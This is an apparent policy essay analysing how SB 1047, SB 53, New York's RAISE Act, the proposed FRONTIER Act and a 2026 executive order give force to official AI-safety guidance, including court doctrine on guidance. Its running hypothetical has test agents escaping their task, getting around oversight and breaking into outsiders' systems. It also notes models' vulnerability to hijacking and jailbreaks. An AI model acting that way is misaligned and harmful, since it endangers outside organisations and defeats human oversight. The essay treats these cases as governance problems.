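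In an ordinary negligence case, the injured party can sue only after something has gone wrong. SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue as well, for breach of a statutory duty of reasonable care. The bill listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" to whether a developer had met that duty. One was how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Official guidance was not on the list, but it could have influenced a case through rivals' behaviour. If the recommendation had persuaded all the developer's rivals to isolate their agents, the developer's own protocol would have looked inferior.

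A safe harbour protects developers that follow the guidance, but does not let the state punish a developer merely for ignoring it. A legislature might require developers to contain the agents they test, and provide that cutting the agents off from the internet meets this duty. The developer in the example would lose that protection and, if the attorney general sued, would have to show that its other precautions were good enough. The EU's presumption of conformity for technical standards works similarly.

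The RAISE Act also offers a safe harbour by letting developers follow designated federal guidance on incident reporting, though the guidance becomes binding on those that do. The federal requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer declares to New York's office that it will rely on them. The developer can later revoke its declaration, and the office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

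A safe harbour may protect developers who follow inadequate guidance. A developer might block its agents' internet access, as the guidance recommends, but know that they can still reach outside systems through a badly configured internal server. A carelessly drafted safe harbour would still protect that developer. The drafter can prevent this by denying protection to a developer that knew the recommended precaution would not work.

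The highest level is a binding rule, which lets the state punish a developer for leaving its agents online even if nobody is hurt. The body needs a statute that gives it the power to make such a rule, and the RAISE Act probably doesn't. It authorises New York's office to make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", but no provision sets out how developers must isolate their tests. The Act does require safety frameworks to describe how a developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. So the office could plausibly require frameworks to state whether test agents can reach the internet. A developer that truthfully disclosed that its agents were online would owe no penalty, but if it left this out, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million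 for each later one.

Even a full first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any developer above the Act's $500 million revenue threshold.

Follow-or-explain probably suits this recommendation best. A developer may have a sound reason to test some agents online, and officials cannot foresee every test. Developers would have to disclose that reason under a duty to explain, whereas a ban would stop careful tests as well as careless ones. But an agent that is good at breaking into computers could seriously harm outsiders within hours, long before anyone had read the explanation. A drafter could therefore forbid internet access for agents that have shown dangerous hacking ability and require only an explanation for testing the rest online.

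### SB 1047: how the guidance lost its force

Between March and August 2024, California's legislators moved SB 1047's guidance from near the top of this scale to near the bottom. The original bill put a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Division was to "issue guidance, standards, and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon that could kill many people.

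The bill tied these documents to developers' duties. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. It had to incorporate all "covered guidance" in that decision and certify the result under penalty of perjury. If it could not rule the capabilities out, it had to implement all the covered guidance, along with other safeguards, before training. For a developer in that position, leaving test agents online against the Division's advice would have broken the law.

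Besides the Division's own documents, "covered guidance" also included guidance from NIST, applicable standards from standards organisations, and industry best practices, among them the safety practices of companies with comparable models. These sources could easily conflict. For example, a developer could hardly follow both a Division recommendation to isolate agents and a standards organisation's recommendation to test them in realistic conditions. Because other companies' practices counted as guidance, a rival could also have changed what the law required by improving its own testing.

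This draft is the best example for those who fear that frontier AI bodies will set standards without answering to anyone. The Division would have written the recommendations, accredited the private auditors who checked that developers followed them, and advised the attorney general on violations. It would also have proposed model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by an AI model, though the instructions would have gone to California's Judicial Council before any jury. The bill would have let the attorney general go to court only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the remedies were severe and included shutting down or deleting the model.

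By June the design had changed, and the Division was now in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In the committee's summary, the Division no longer had a broad duty to issue standards and best practices, and would write guidance only on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency. But it had gained the power to change by regulation, from 2027, how much computing power brought a model under the law.

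The Chamber of Progress and a coalition of other industry associations opposed the bill in the Senate, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet were among its opponents by the time it reached the Assembly. The Assembly committee replied to what it called "misconception" about the bill, writing that it would not create a state licensing regime, ban models above a certain size, impose exorbitant costs on startups, or put a permanent kill switch in models that the public could download. The committee argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. To explain why developers could not be left to oversee themselves, it quoted a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

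The committee was right that a startup could not have trained a covered model from scratch without spending at least $100 million on computing, and only the legislature could change that figure. But the bill also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing covered model. The committee's summary gives no minimum cost for those, and the Division could set their computing threshold. Startups therefore had some reason to worry, and the final bill added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

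The claim that the proposal would not have created a licensing regime is also less convincing than it sounds. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a private auditor before releasing a covered model, and the Division would have decided which auditors could issue one. The state would not have licensed each model itself, but every release would still have needed permission from a state-approved auditor. The final bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit.

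The text that the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August dropped the Division but kept the Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it to nine members. Each year, the Government Operations Agency would update the computing thresholds by regulation, issue binding requirements for audits, and publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The Board would have to approve all three before they took effect. Developers would only have to consider the guidance, while an auditor that intentionally or recklessly broke the audit regulations could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation.

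The guidance might have had more influence than this suggests. The bill allowed it to include "more specific components of, or requirements under" developers' legal duties. So the agency could have published its view of what the law required, and developers would have been free to disagree after considering it. A judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would probably have wanted to know the agency's view.

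California's audit regulations would have had to be "at a minimum" consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. The institute could not make binding rules itself, but its guidance on audits would have limited the binding rules that California could make. This would have exposed the state to the kind of trouble that CAISI ran into in 2026, when a change of political direction in Washington could affect what the institute published.

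The nine-member Board was meant to answer the complaint about accountability. The governor would appoint five members, subject to state Senate confirmation. These would include experts in AI safety, weapons and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose two more. This gave the legislature a share in the appointments, which the FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, does not give Congress.

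The Board's independence was more doubtful. Members could not take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time. They also could not have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, which would have made the industry seat hard to fill. An engineer from a leading developer would usually own shares in it, and one from a company with no covered models would know less about the work.

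Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto statement, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was objecting to the evidence behind the bill, and a nine-member board could not have answered that objection. The statement led to the expert group that produced the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues, and to a successor law that gave the state much less power.

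### SB 53: advice to the legislature

SB 53 sets no standards for developers' safety frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, early drafts would have let the attorney general change the law's definitions by regulation. The final law instead leaves those changes to the Legislature, which the Department of Technology advises each year. Lawfare describes this as a feedback loop that lets the law adapt promptly to new capabilities, safety research and international norms.

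"Promptly" may be optimistic. The threshold in SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models as of late 2025, the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, although CAISI's tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Department of Technology decides that the threshold is too high, it can say so in its first report in 2027. Legislators must then write a bill, pass it and get it signed, so the change might not bind anyone until 2028. SB 1047 would have required the agency to issue its first updated threshold by 1 January 2027, without another vote. (Its $100 million cost minimum might still have left out a model that was cheap to train.)

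This delay results from having elected legislators decide whom the law covers. It seems reasonable for deciding which companies should have legal duties, because a lower threshold could impose those duties on firms that nobody had in mind when the law passed. It is harder to justify for technical questions that come up every few months, and SB 53 leaves several of those open.

Ziosi and colleagues call the law's approach "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues present this as a response to a dilemma. If the state acts too early, it may entrench policies that do not work, and if it waits, the public may be exposed to serious harm. Disclosure should produce the evidence for better laws later. But like Bommasani and colleagues, they expect early choices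 to last, including how detailed a framework must be.

It is unclear who in California will make those choices. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 does not give the responsible agency broad rulemaking authority. If a developer publishes a two-page framework, the attorney general can argue in court that it is too thin, or the Legislature can amend the law. In the meantime, developers will look for advice elsewhere, and *Trust but Verify* was written partly to provide it. Michael Chen, one of its authors, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another author has moved to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

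They did the work before they moved, and there is no sign of impropriety. But the example weakens the claim that a legislature can avoid unaccountable standard-setting by refusing to let officials issue guidance, because someone else will write it anyway. A private institute does not have to publish a draft, answer comments or explain itself to a legislative committee, whereas a state can impose all those duties on a public office.

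If California's officials recommended that developers isolate test agents, SB 53 would not require developers to follow that advice. The state could act against a company that broke a promise in its own framework to isolate them, but it could not turn the recommendation into a rule.

### New York: an office that can make rules

New York's RAISE Act began as a bill closer to SB 1047, but amendments brought it closer to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she complained in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 dealt with this mainly by following California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. They also let DIGIT, the office within DFS, make rules, a power that California had rejected. The law firm expects DFS may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity, which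 it has regulated for almost a decade.

DIGIT has so far only made preparations and issued guidance. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. A late-November compliance guide in the National Law Review relies on the Act and on DFS guidance about filing deadlines, and mentions no proposed rule. Developers therefore have to prepare for January using the statute and instructions that DFS can change without notice and comment.

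It is uncertain whether DIGIT can impose additional reporting or publication requirements, such as a requirement to report what a developer did after an incident. Under the Act, the office "may consider" such requirements, and a developer could argue that considering a requirement is different from imposing one. The more natural reading is that the legislature wanted the office to be able to impose them, since it put the sentence in a section headed "Rulemaking authority". Still, a drafter elsewhere would do better to write "may require".

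Penalties are a more serious limit. The attorney general can seek the $1 million and $3 million penalties only from a large developer, and only if that developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. A rule about anything else would not carry these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them.

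DIGIT itself can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, but it must hold a hearing first. A company that refused to file for a year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The Act also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without filing the statement, and a court order enforcing that ban would matter far more than the fine. Infobae reports that a state spokeswoman did not give details of how New York would act against companies that did not register. Enforcement may become clearer now that the attorney general has set up an AI unit, which she announced on 17 November.

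New York's politicians already want stricter rules. When Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September, she said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. DIGIT probably could not impose one under its present powers, for the same reason it could not order developers to isolate their agents. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would turn the present maximum penalties into daily ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. The bill would also require yearly outside audits and make a senior officer certify filings.

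If the developer had promised to isolate its agents and then left them online for a month, it would owe at most $1 million for a first violation under the present Act, assuming a court treated the month as one violation. A company might regard that as a cost of testing. The new bill's daily fines would raise the maximum to $30 million. But larger fines for breaking promises also give developers a stronger incentive to promise little, so heavier penalties work best when the state also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

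### The FRONTIER Act: minimum requirements

The FRONTIER Act would set such a minimum nationwide. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July text would require the Under Secretary to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days. One would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Another would govern how private verifiers obtain and keep their licences. The third would define when a developer has changed a model or a framework enough to trigger new disclosures.

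The sponsors describe this power as narrow, and it is narrow in procedure because the Under Secretary would have to use notice and comment. But the power over frameworks could reach far into how companies work. Frameworks would have to cover deployment, internal use and incident response, among other things, and developers would have to follow them. The Under Secretary might therefore require every framework to provide for isolating agents during tests. A large developer that left its agents online during tests would then face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, even if the agents had harmed no one.

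The bill might also make some guidance binding without a rule. According to the sponsors' summary, frameworks would have to incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices, whereas the RAISE Act only requires a developer to describe how it handles such practices. If CAISI recommended isolating agents and most of the industry did so, the Justice Department or a participating state attorney general could argue that the practice had become widely accepted and that every large developer must adopt it. This would bring back a milder form of SB 1047's "covered guidance". Developers would struggle to know when a recommendation had enough support to become a duty, and the minimum requirements would be a good place to settle this.

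| Text | What developers must do with official guidance | Rules the body could make | Who could change the computing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Incorporate it; in some cases implement all of it | Accreditation standards for auditors | Not among the Division's listed duties |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Consider it | Thresholds and audit requirements | State agency, with the Board's approval |
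| SB 53 | No specific duty to follow state guidance | No broad rulemaking power | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| RAISE Act | Describe how they incorporate standards and best practices | Rules to implement the Act | Presumably the legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Incorporate it if it is widely accepted | Framework minimums, verifier licences, definitions of major changes | Under Secretary, but only upwards |

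The FRONTIER Act is more cautious about whom it covers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by rule, which could release companies from the law, but only Congress could lower them to cover more. This protects smaller firms from officials who want to expand their office's reach, and it partly answers the objection to unelected rule-makers.

It also means that the law would miss some dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power, which the Carnegie Endowment considers possible as algorithms improve. Such a model could fall below the federal threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. The states might not be able to act either, because the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. A drafter who accepts that only legislators should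 widen the law could still let the office lower a threshold temporarily, with the change lapsing unless Congress approved it within, say, a year.

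## Judging whether guidance bypasses the legislature

A legislature can decide for itself which developers a law covers, as Congress would under the FRONTIER Act, and still leave officials to recommend what those developers should do. Critics of official guidance think this already gives away too much. Their argument has four premises:

1. The legislature passes a vague statute, or no statute at all.
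2. Officials fill the gap with guidance that contains policy choices.
3. Firms follow the guidance, although it does not bind them.
4. No legislator votes on the guidance, and courts rarely review it.

If all of this is true, officials can make policy for an industry without the approval of anyone elected. This complaint is much older than AI. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington described how Congress passes a broad statute, the agency adds broad regulations, and years of circulars and memoranda then expand what the regulations require without public input. *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, applied the complaint to AI, mainly to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a good test of whether technical guidance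 contains policy choices.

### The values in NIST's framework

NIST published the framework in January 2023 as a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. It is older than CAISI and has little to do with the models CAISI tests. According to the Foundation's essay, the framework mentions generative AI only twice in its 42 pages.

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary framework and listed fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthiness that NIST should define. So legislators did vote on whether NIST should deal with the subject. But the provision was a small part of an enormous defence bill, and Congress left the meaning of fairness to NIST.

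In the fairness section of *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST acknowledges that fairness is hard to define because cultures differ about it, and names three kinds of bias. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants. If the training data included few women, the model may judge women less accurately, which is a statistical bias. If a manager treats a rough score as a final verdict, that is a human-cognitive bias. If the company has always promoted graduates of a few universities, the model may accurately learn that preference and repeat it, which is a systemic bias. NIST writes that all three can occur without any intent to discriminate, and that a system may still be unfair after its developers have reduced them, for instance because it makes existing disparities worse.

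Although a statistician can check whether the training data included enough women, statistics can't settle whether an employer should correct a disparity that its data accurately records. Americans have argued about that in courts and elections for decades. NIST seems to have recognized this limit, since it writes that measuring a trade-off does not show how to resolve it, because the answer depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". It also included systemic bias deliberately. Its earlier *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* says that existing remedies concentrated on data and algorithms and overlooked human and institutional causes.

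The Foundation objects that all this gives companies a huge amount of work "in service of a progressive cultural agenda". It also has a more practical complaint that doesn't depend on one's politics. The framework contains hundreds of recommendations, including one to discuss trade-offs with trade associations, environmental groups, end users and affected communities. No company could follow them all, so a critic can always find one it didn't follow.

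NIST consulted the public, although the law on guidance did not require it to. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. That is more consultation than many binding rules receive. But people who disagree about disparities will still disagree after being consulted, and NIST had to publish a framework despite that disagreement.

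The Trump administration sided with the critics and, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revision as in progress and displayed the 2023 passages on bias. NIST has meanwhile kept building on the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

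It is unclear how much the instruction will change. The fairness passage mentions "equality and equity" but not diversity or inclusion, so NIST could delete one word and keep all three kinds of bias, or it could drop systemic bias altogether. NIST could do either without congressional approval.

The administration's vocabulary has reached newer documents much faster. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft classification of attacks and defences issued in November, therefore covers "Agentic SI Systems". The change may be cosmetic, since the rest of the draft deals with ordinary security research. But a developer that keeps its internal documents in line with NIST's terms must now edit them because the White House prefers a different name.

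Guidance on catastrophic risk can involve political choices, even though almost everyone wants to prevent catastrophes. For example, NIST plans to write voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their intended task during training or evaluation. Suppose NIST recommends that a developer give a warning within a day to any organisation whose systems its agent has entered. Engineers can tell NIST how quickly a developer could trace the intrusion. NIST would still have to weigh the victim's interest in an early warning against the developer's interest in finishing its investigation first, and a legislature might weigh those interests differently.

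The premise that guidance contains policy choices is therefore correct. The framework's history also shows that elected politicians can influence those choices, though so far the President, not Congress, has done so.

### Whether firms obey

The best evidence on whether firms follow guidance comes from Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. About half of them worked in industry and a quarter in the agencies, and most of the others came from campaign groups and unions. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, but nearly half of the interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Parrillo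 (2018) told a House committee that he had studied only documents that were supposed to be nonbinding.

Parrillo began with well-connected people and asked each interviewee to suggest others. This is a sensible way to find people who know how guidance works in practice, but the sample isn't random, so the study can't show what share of firms comply. The study also predates the first frontier AI bodies by more than six years.

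Parrillo's interviewees described four pressures to follow guidance. The first comes from needing an agency's permission. A former senior FDA official gave him two rules for getting a drug approved: "first, find out what FDA wants", and "second, do it and don't argue". The threat of delay can be as strong a pressure as the threat of refusal. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, so they do what the certifying office asks. A paper mill has more room to argue about its new permit, because the old one stays valid until the EPA decides. The pressure can also end once the agency grants permission. Pesticide makers follow the EPA's advice on safety studies until it registers their product, and after that they can politely decline further requests.

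Firms that constantly deal with an agency have another reason to follow its guidance. They will sooner or later break some complicated rule, and they want the agency to trust them when they do. Their compliance officers also tend to favour following guidance because their careers depend partly on good relations with regulators. Finally, a firm that an agency might punish has to consider how likely it is to get caught and lose, how large the penalty would be, and how much the proceedings would cost even if it won.

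Firms are less likely to follow guidance where these pressures are weak. Parrillo's examples include workplace safety rules for most employers, except large ones, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work.

The table applies this to three frontier AI bodies. It leaves out compliance officers, whose influence depends more on the developer than on the body.

| Source of pressure | CAISI | New York's DIGIT, from January 2027 | EU AI Office |
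|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to release a model | None | None, but a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate | None |
| Continuing dealings | Voluntary testing agreements | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports | Evaluations, incident reports and a code of practice |
| Later penalties | None | $1,000 a day for a missing statement; up to $1 million or $3 million in court | The Commission can fine |

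On this evidence, developers probably feel free to ignore CAISI's advice when they disagree with it, and are probably much more careful with the EU AI Office's. They might treat CAISI's advice more as a drug company treats the FDA's if they believed that pleasing federal testers would protect them from something like the export controls of June 2026.

Other institutions can also make advice binding by adopting it. For example, federal contractors now have to implement NIST's main catalogue of security controls. Mondaq's August 2026 commentary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says that NIST's draft advice on securing AI data centres may also end up in government contracts.

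The Foundation for American Innovation makes its strongest case on whether guidance bypasses the legislature. The Biden White House told federal agencies to incorporate best practices from the risk framework "as appropriate" in their own use of AI. A privacy group cited the framework in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission against OpenAI. Bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado named it as a standard for companies that use AI in important decisions about people.

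Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A complaint is only an accusation, and the Virginia and Connecticut bills failed. The Foundation worried that a President could extend the White House instructions to every federal contractor and grant recipient, but the Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025. Colorado passed its bill in 2024. The law accepted an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as an alternative to NIST's framework, so companies had some choice. However, it referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so a revision ordered by the White House could change which text the law referred to without a vote by the state legislature.

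The Foundation calls the whole process "a power grab, plain and simple", but Parrillo found in his interviews that officials seldom set out to coerce anyone, and that the pressure to comply usually came from the statutes they worked under. Agencies also had good reasons to refuse exceptions, since a firm that followed the guidance would object if its competitor did not have to. If he is right, a legislature that wants guidance to stay optional should look at how its own statutes create pressure to follow it, because replacing the officials would change little.

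### What the courts would do about "best practices"

Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence law ordering CAISI's director to publish best practices for preventing catastrophic risk from frontier models. A developer that disliked the resulting document could challenge it in several ways, but most would fail because the document would not require anyone to do anything.

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts policy statements, which tell the public how an agency plans to use its discretion, and interpretive rules, which explain how it reads the law, from notice and comment. CAISI's document would arguably be neither, because CAISI has no discretion over developers and no law to enforce against them. The developer might still complain that CAISI had skipped notice and comment, but the document would be plain advice, and a court would have even less reason to require the procedure for advice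 than for the exempt documents.

A better argument would be that the advice was really a rule. This worked in *Appalachian Power*, where the EPA had issued guidance on when state officials who grant air pollution permits should demand more monitoring than existing standards required. The document ended with a disclaimer that it was only guidance, but the court disregarded the disclaimer. It reasoned that a document is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads people to believe they must comply to get a valid permit. The court threw out the guidance because the EPA had not used notice and comment.

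CAISI grants no permits and punishes no one, so the developer could not make the same case against it. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would be more open to that challenge. If that official published "best practices" and then refused a licence to any verifier that did not apply them, a court could well decide that the practices were rules.

Such victories are uncommon, though. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court rejected a challenge to EPA guidance on coal mining permits because applicants could legally ignore it. Parrillo found that judges mostly look for mandatory words such as "shall", and that agencies have learned to avoid them. He found only one appeals court decision that clearly rested on how rigidly the agency applied its guidance, and not also on the wording. It concerned President Obama's plan to defer deportations, and the Supreme Court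 split four to four when it reviewed the case.

The Constitution also bars Congress from delegating its legislative power, but Congress may give an agency discretion if it provides an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to pursue and boundaries to respect. A law telling CAISI to publish advice would easily meet this test, since advice gives CAISI no power over anyone. The test would matter if Congress also required developers to follow the advice.

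The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests that Congress could do this without writing much detail. The Federal Communications Commission makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. In December 2021 it set the payments for the following quarter at 25.2 percent of the relevant revenue. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that Congress had not really limited the amount. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote that the Commission could collect only what was "sufficient" for the programme, and that the statute set out whom the programme should help and what kinds of service it could fund.

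The case is useful to anyone drafting an AI law because Congress faced a similar problem with changing technology. Congress described the subsidised services as an "evolving level" and let the Commission update them, but required it to consider fixed criteria, such as whether a service was essential to education, health or safety, and whether most residential customers already had it.

"Preventing catastrophic risk" is a weaker instruction. Almost any precaution reduces risk a little, so the phrase gives developers little protection against excessive demands. Adopting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would help. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Congress could also require the office to consider the cost of each practice.

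It is uncertain how much detail a court would require from Congress. Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will affect the whole economy than when it addresses a narrow subject, and the *Yale Journal on Regulation* notes that all three main opinions in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* emphasize this principle. Only a few companies develop frontier models, but a large part of the economy uses them, so a court could treat the subject as either narrow or economy-wide. Even so, the developer would be unlikely to win. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case.

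SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Kavanaugh left open whether he would decide differently for an independent agency that makes policy. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made most such agencies answerable to the President, so that question probably matters less now.

According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Court has lost interest in strengthening this limit because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. One is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance, in that case to shift electricity generation away from coal. If CAISI announced that no developer could release a model without following its best practices, a court would ask where Congress had given it that power, and a duty to publish advice would not be enough. Minimum requirements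 for safety frameworks would be easier to defend under the FRONTIER Act, which would expressly authorise them.

The other is *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, under the *Chevron* case, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. Courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they can still find the agency's reading persuasive. Suppose CAISI's best practices covered job losses, on the theory that mass unemployment would be a catastrophe. If a challenge ever reached a court, the judge would not have to accept that theory. Courts can also use *Loper Bright* to narrow an agency's power without striking down its statute. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while reading the FCC's authority more narrowly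 than the dissenters did.

*Loper Bright*, however, changes little for guidance, because courts had rarely given informal guidance full *Chevron* deference. A developer would also have to show that the guidance had harmed it before a court would hear its challenge, and it could hardly do so when it was free to ignore the document.

These decisions may encourage agencies to use more guidance, because they make binding rules easier to challenge but mostly don't affect advice. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours less regulation, predicted this in *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, before *Loper Bright*. It is hard to tell whether this has happened. Parrillo writes that nobody collects all federal guidance, and he cites estimates that it is twenty to two hundred times as long as the regulations.

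California is much stricter. State agencies may not issue or use a guideline, manual or bulletin that amounts to a regulation unless they have formally adopted it as one. Lawyers call documents that break this rule "underground regulations". A document counts as a regulation if the agency means it to apply generally and it implements, interprets or makes specific the law that the agency administers. Federal law exempts interpretations from notice and comment, but California generally does not. A California agency must usually allow at least 45 days for comments and then send the text to the state's Office of Administrative Law for review. Anyone who thinks an agency has skipped these steps can petition that office or go to court.

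A California office that enforced a duty to prevent catastrophic risk would therefore probably have to adopt its "best practices" as regulations, unless the legislature expressly exempted them. An office that only gave technical advice and administered no law would be more likely to avoid this requirement. Similarly, if the state's emergency services office published a general list of events that developers must report under SB 53, it would be interpreting a law it administers and would probably have to adopt the list as a regulation.

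California has closed most of the gap that critics see in federal law, but its officials have lost much of the speed that makes guidance attractive. The ban applies only to state agencies, not to private institutes such as the Carnegie Endowment.

### Who can reverse the choice

Defenders of guidance reply that a legislature chooses to delegate and can change its mind. That is a fair answer about NIST's framework, which Congress requested. Pacific Legal Foundation's *How agencies make law without making law* points to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress strike down a guidance document that functions as a rule and stops the agency from issuing a similar one later. But the President has to sign the resolution, or Congress has to override a veto, so guidance is fairly safe while the President who wanted it is in office. Congress struck down a five-year-old Consumer Financial Protection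 Bureau bulletin on car loans in 2018, only after the presidency had changed hands.

The reply is less convincing for CAISI, because Congress has never written its responsibilities into law. H.R. 9363 would give members a chance to vote on them. Passing the bill would show that Congress wanted someone to make the centre's later recommendations, though it would not make those recommendations any more democratic.

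Guidance can also restrain officials. New York's Department of Financial Services will have to decide when a quarterly risk summary counts as late, even if it never publishes a date. If it does publish one, developers can plan for it and object before they miss a deadline. A former FDA official made a similar point to Parrillo, saying that drug companies should be grateful to learn of the agency's objections before spending $100 million on the wrong study. But this argument supports guidance from bodies that make decisions about firms. CAISI makes hardly any such decisions, so its advice has to be justified by its quality.

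The remaining reply is that developers will make the choice if officials stay silent. Without NIST's planned principles on agent incidents, each company will decide for itself how long to wait before telling an organisation that the company's agent has broken into its systems, and companies have obvious reasons to wait. NIST's staff are unelected too, but legislators can summon their director and ask why they recommended one day rather than three. This is a good reason to let a public body publish its view, but not to make everyone follow that view without a legislative vote.

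The critics are right that guidance contains policy choices and that courts will seldom review it. Their assumptions that statutes are always vague and that firms always obey are weaker. The FRONTIER Act is fairly detailed, and a developer can ignore a body like CAISI if it loses nothing by doing so. Guidance does bypass the legislature when another law adopts whatever the body publishes next, as Colorado's did with NIST's framework. Legislators who want to use an advisory body's work could instead adopt a dated version and vote again when the body revises it. This would be slower, and the law would sometimes enforce outdated advice.

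## When a voluntary review works as a requirement: the US federal scheme of 2026

Companies could read the NIST framework that Colorado's law referred to. But in the summer of 2026 the White House set up a review of frontier models that no statute provides for, and it has not published the terms. The administration calls the review voluntary, while critics call it a licensing system. Which description is right depends on what a developer would lose by refusing the review and whether a court would help the developer.

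### Executive Order 14409

The review grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. An early draft of President Trump's order would have given the government 90 days with such models before release. Trump delayed signing it because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The slimmer order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026) reported.

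The order is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave three departments 60 days to design the scheme: the Treasury, the War Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

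Under the scheme, a developer whose new model finds software flaws better than any earlier one can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether it passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order does not limit the time between the partners' access and public release, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

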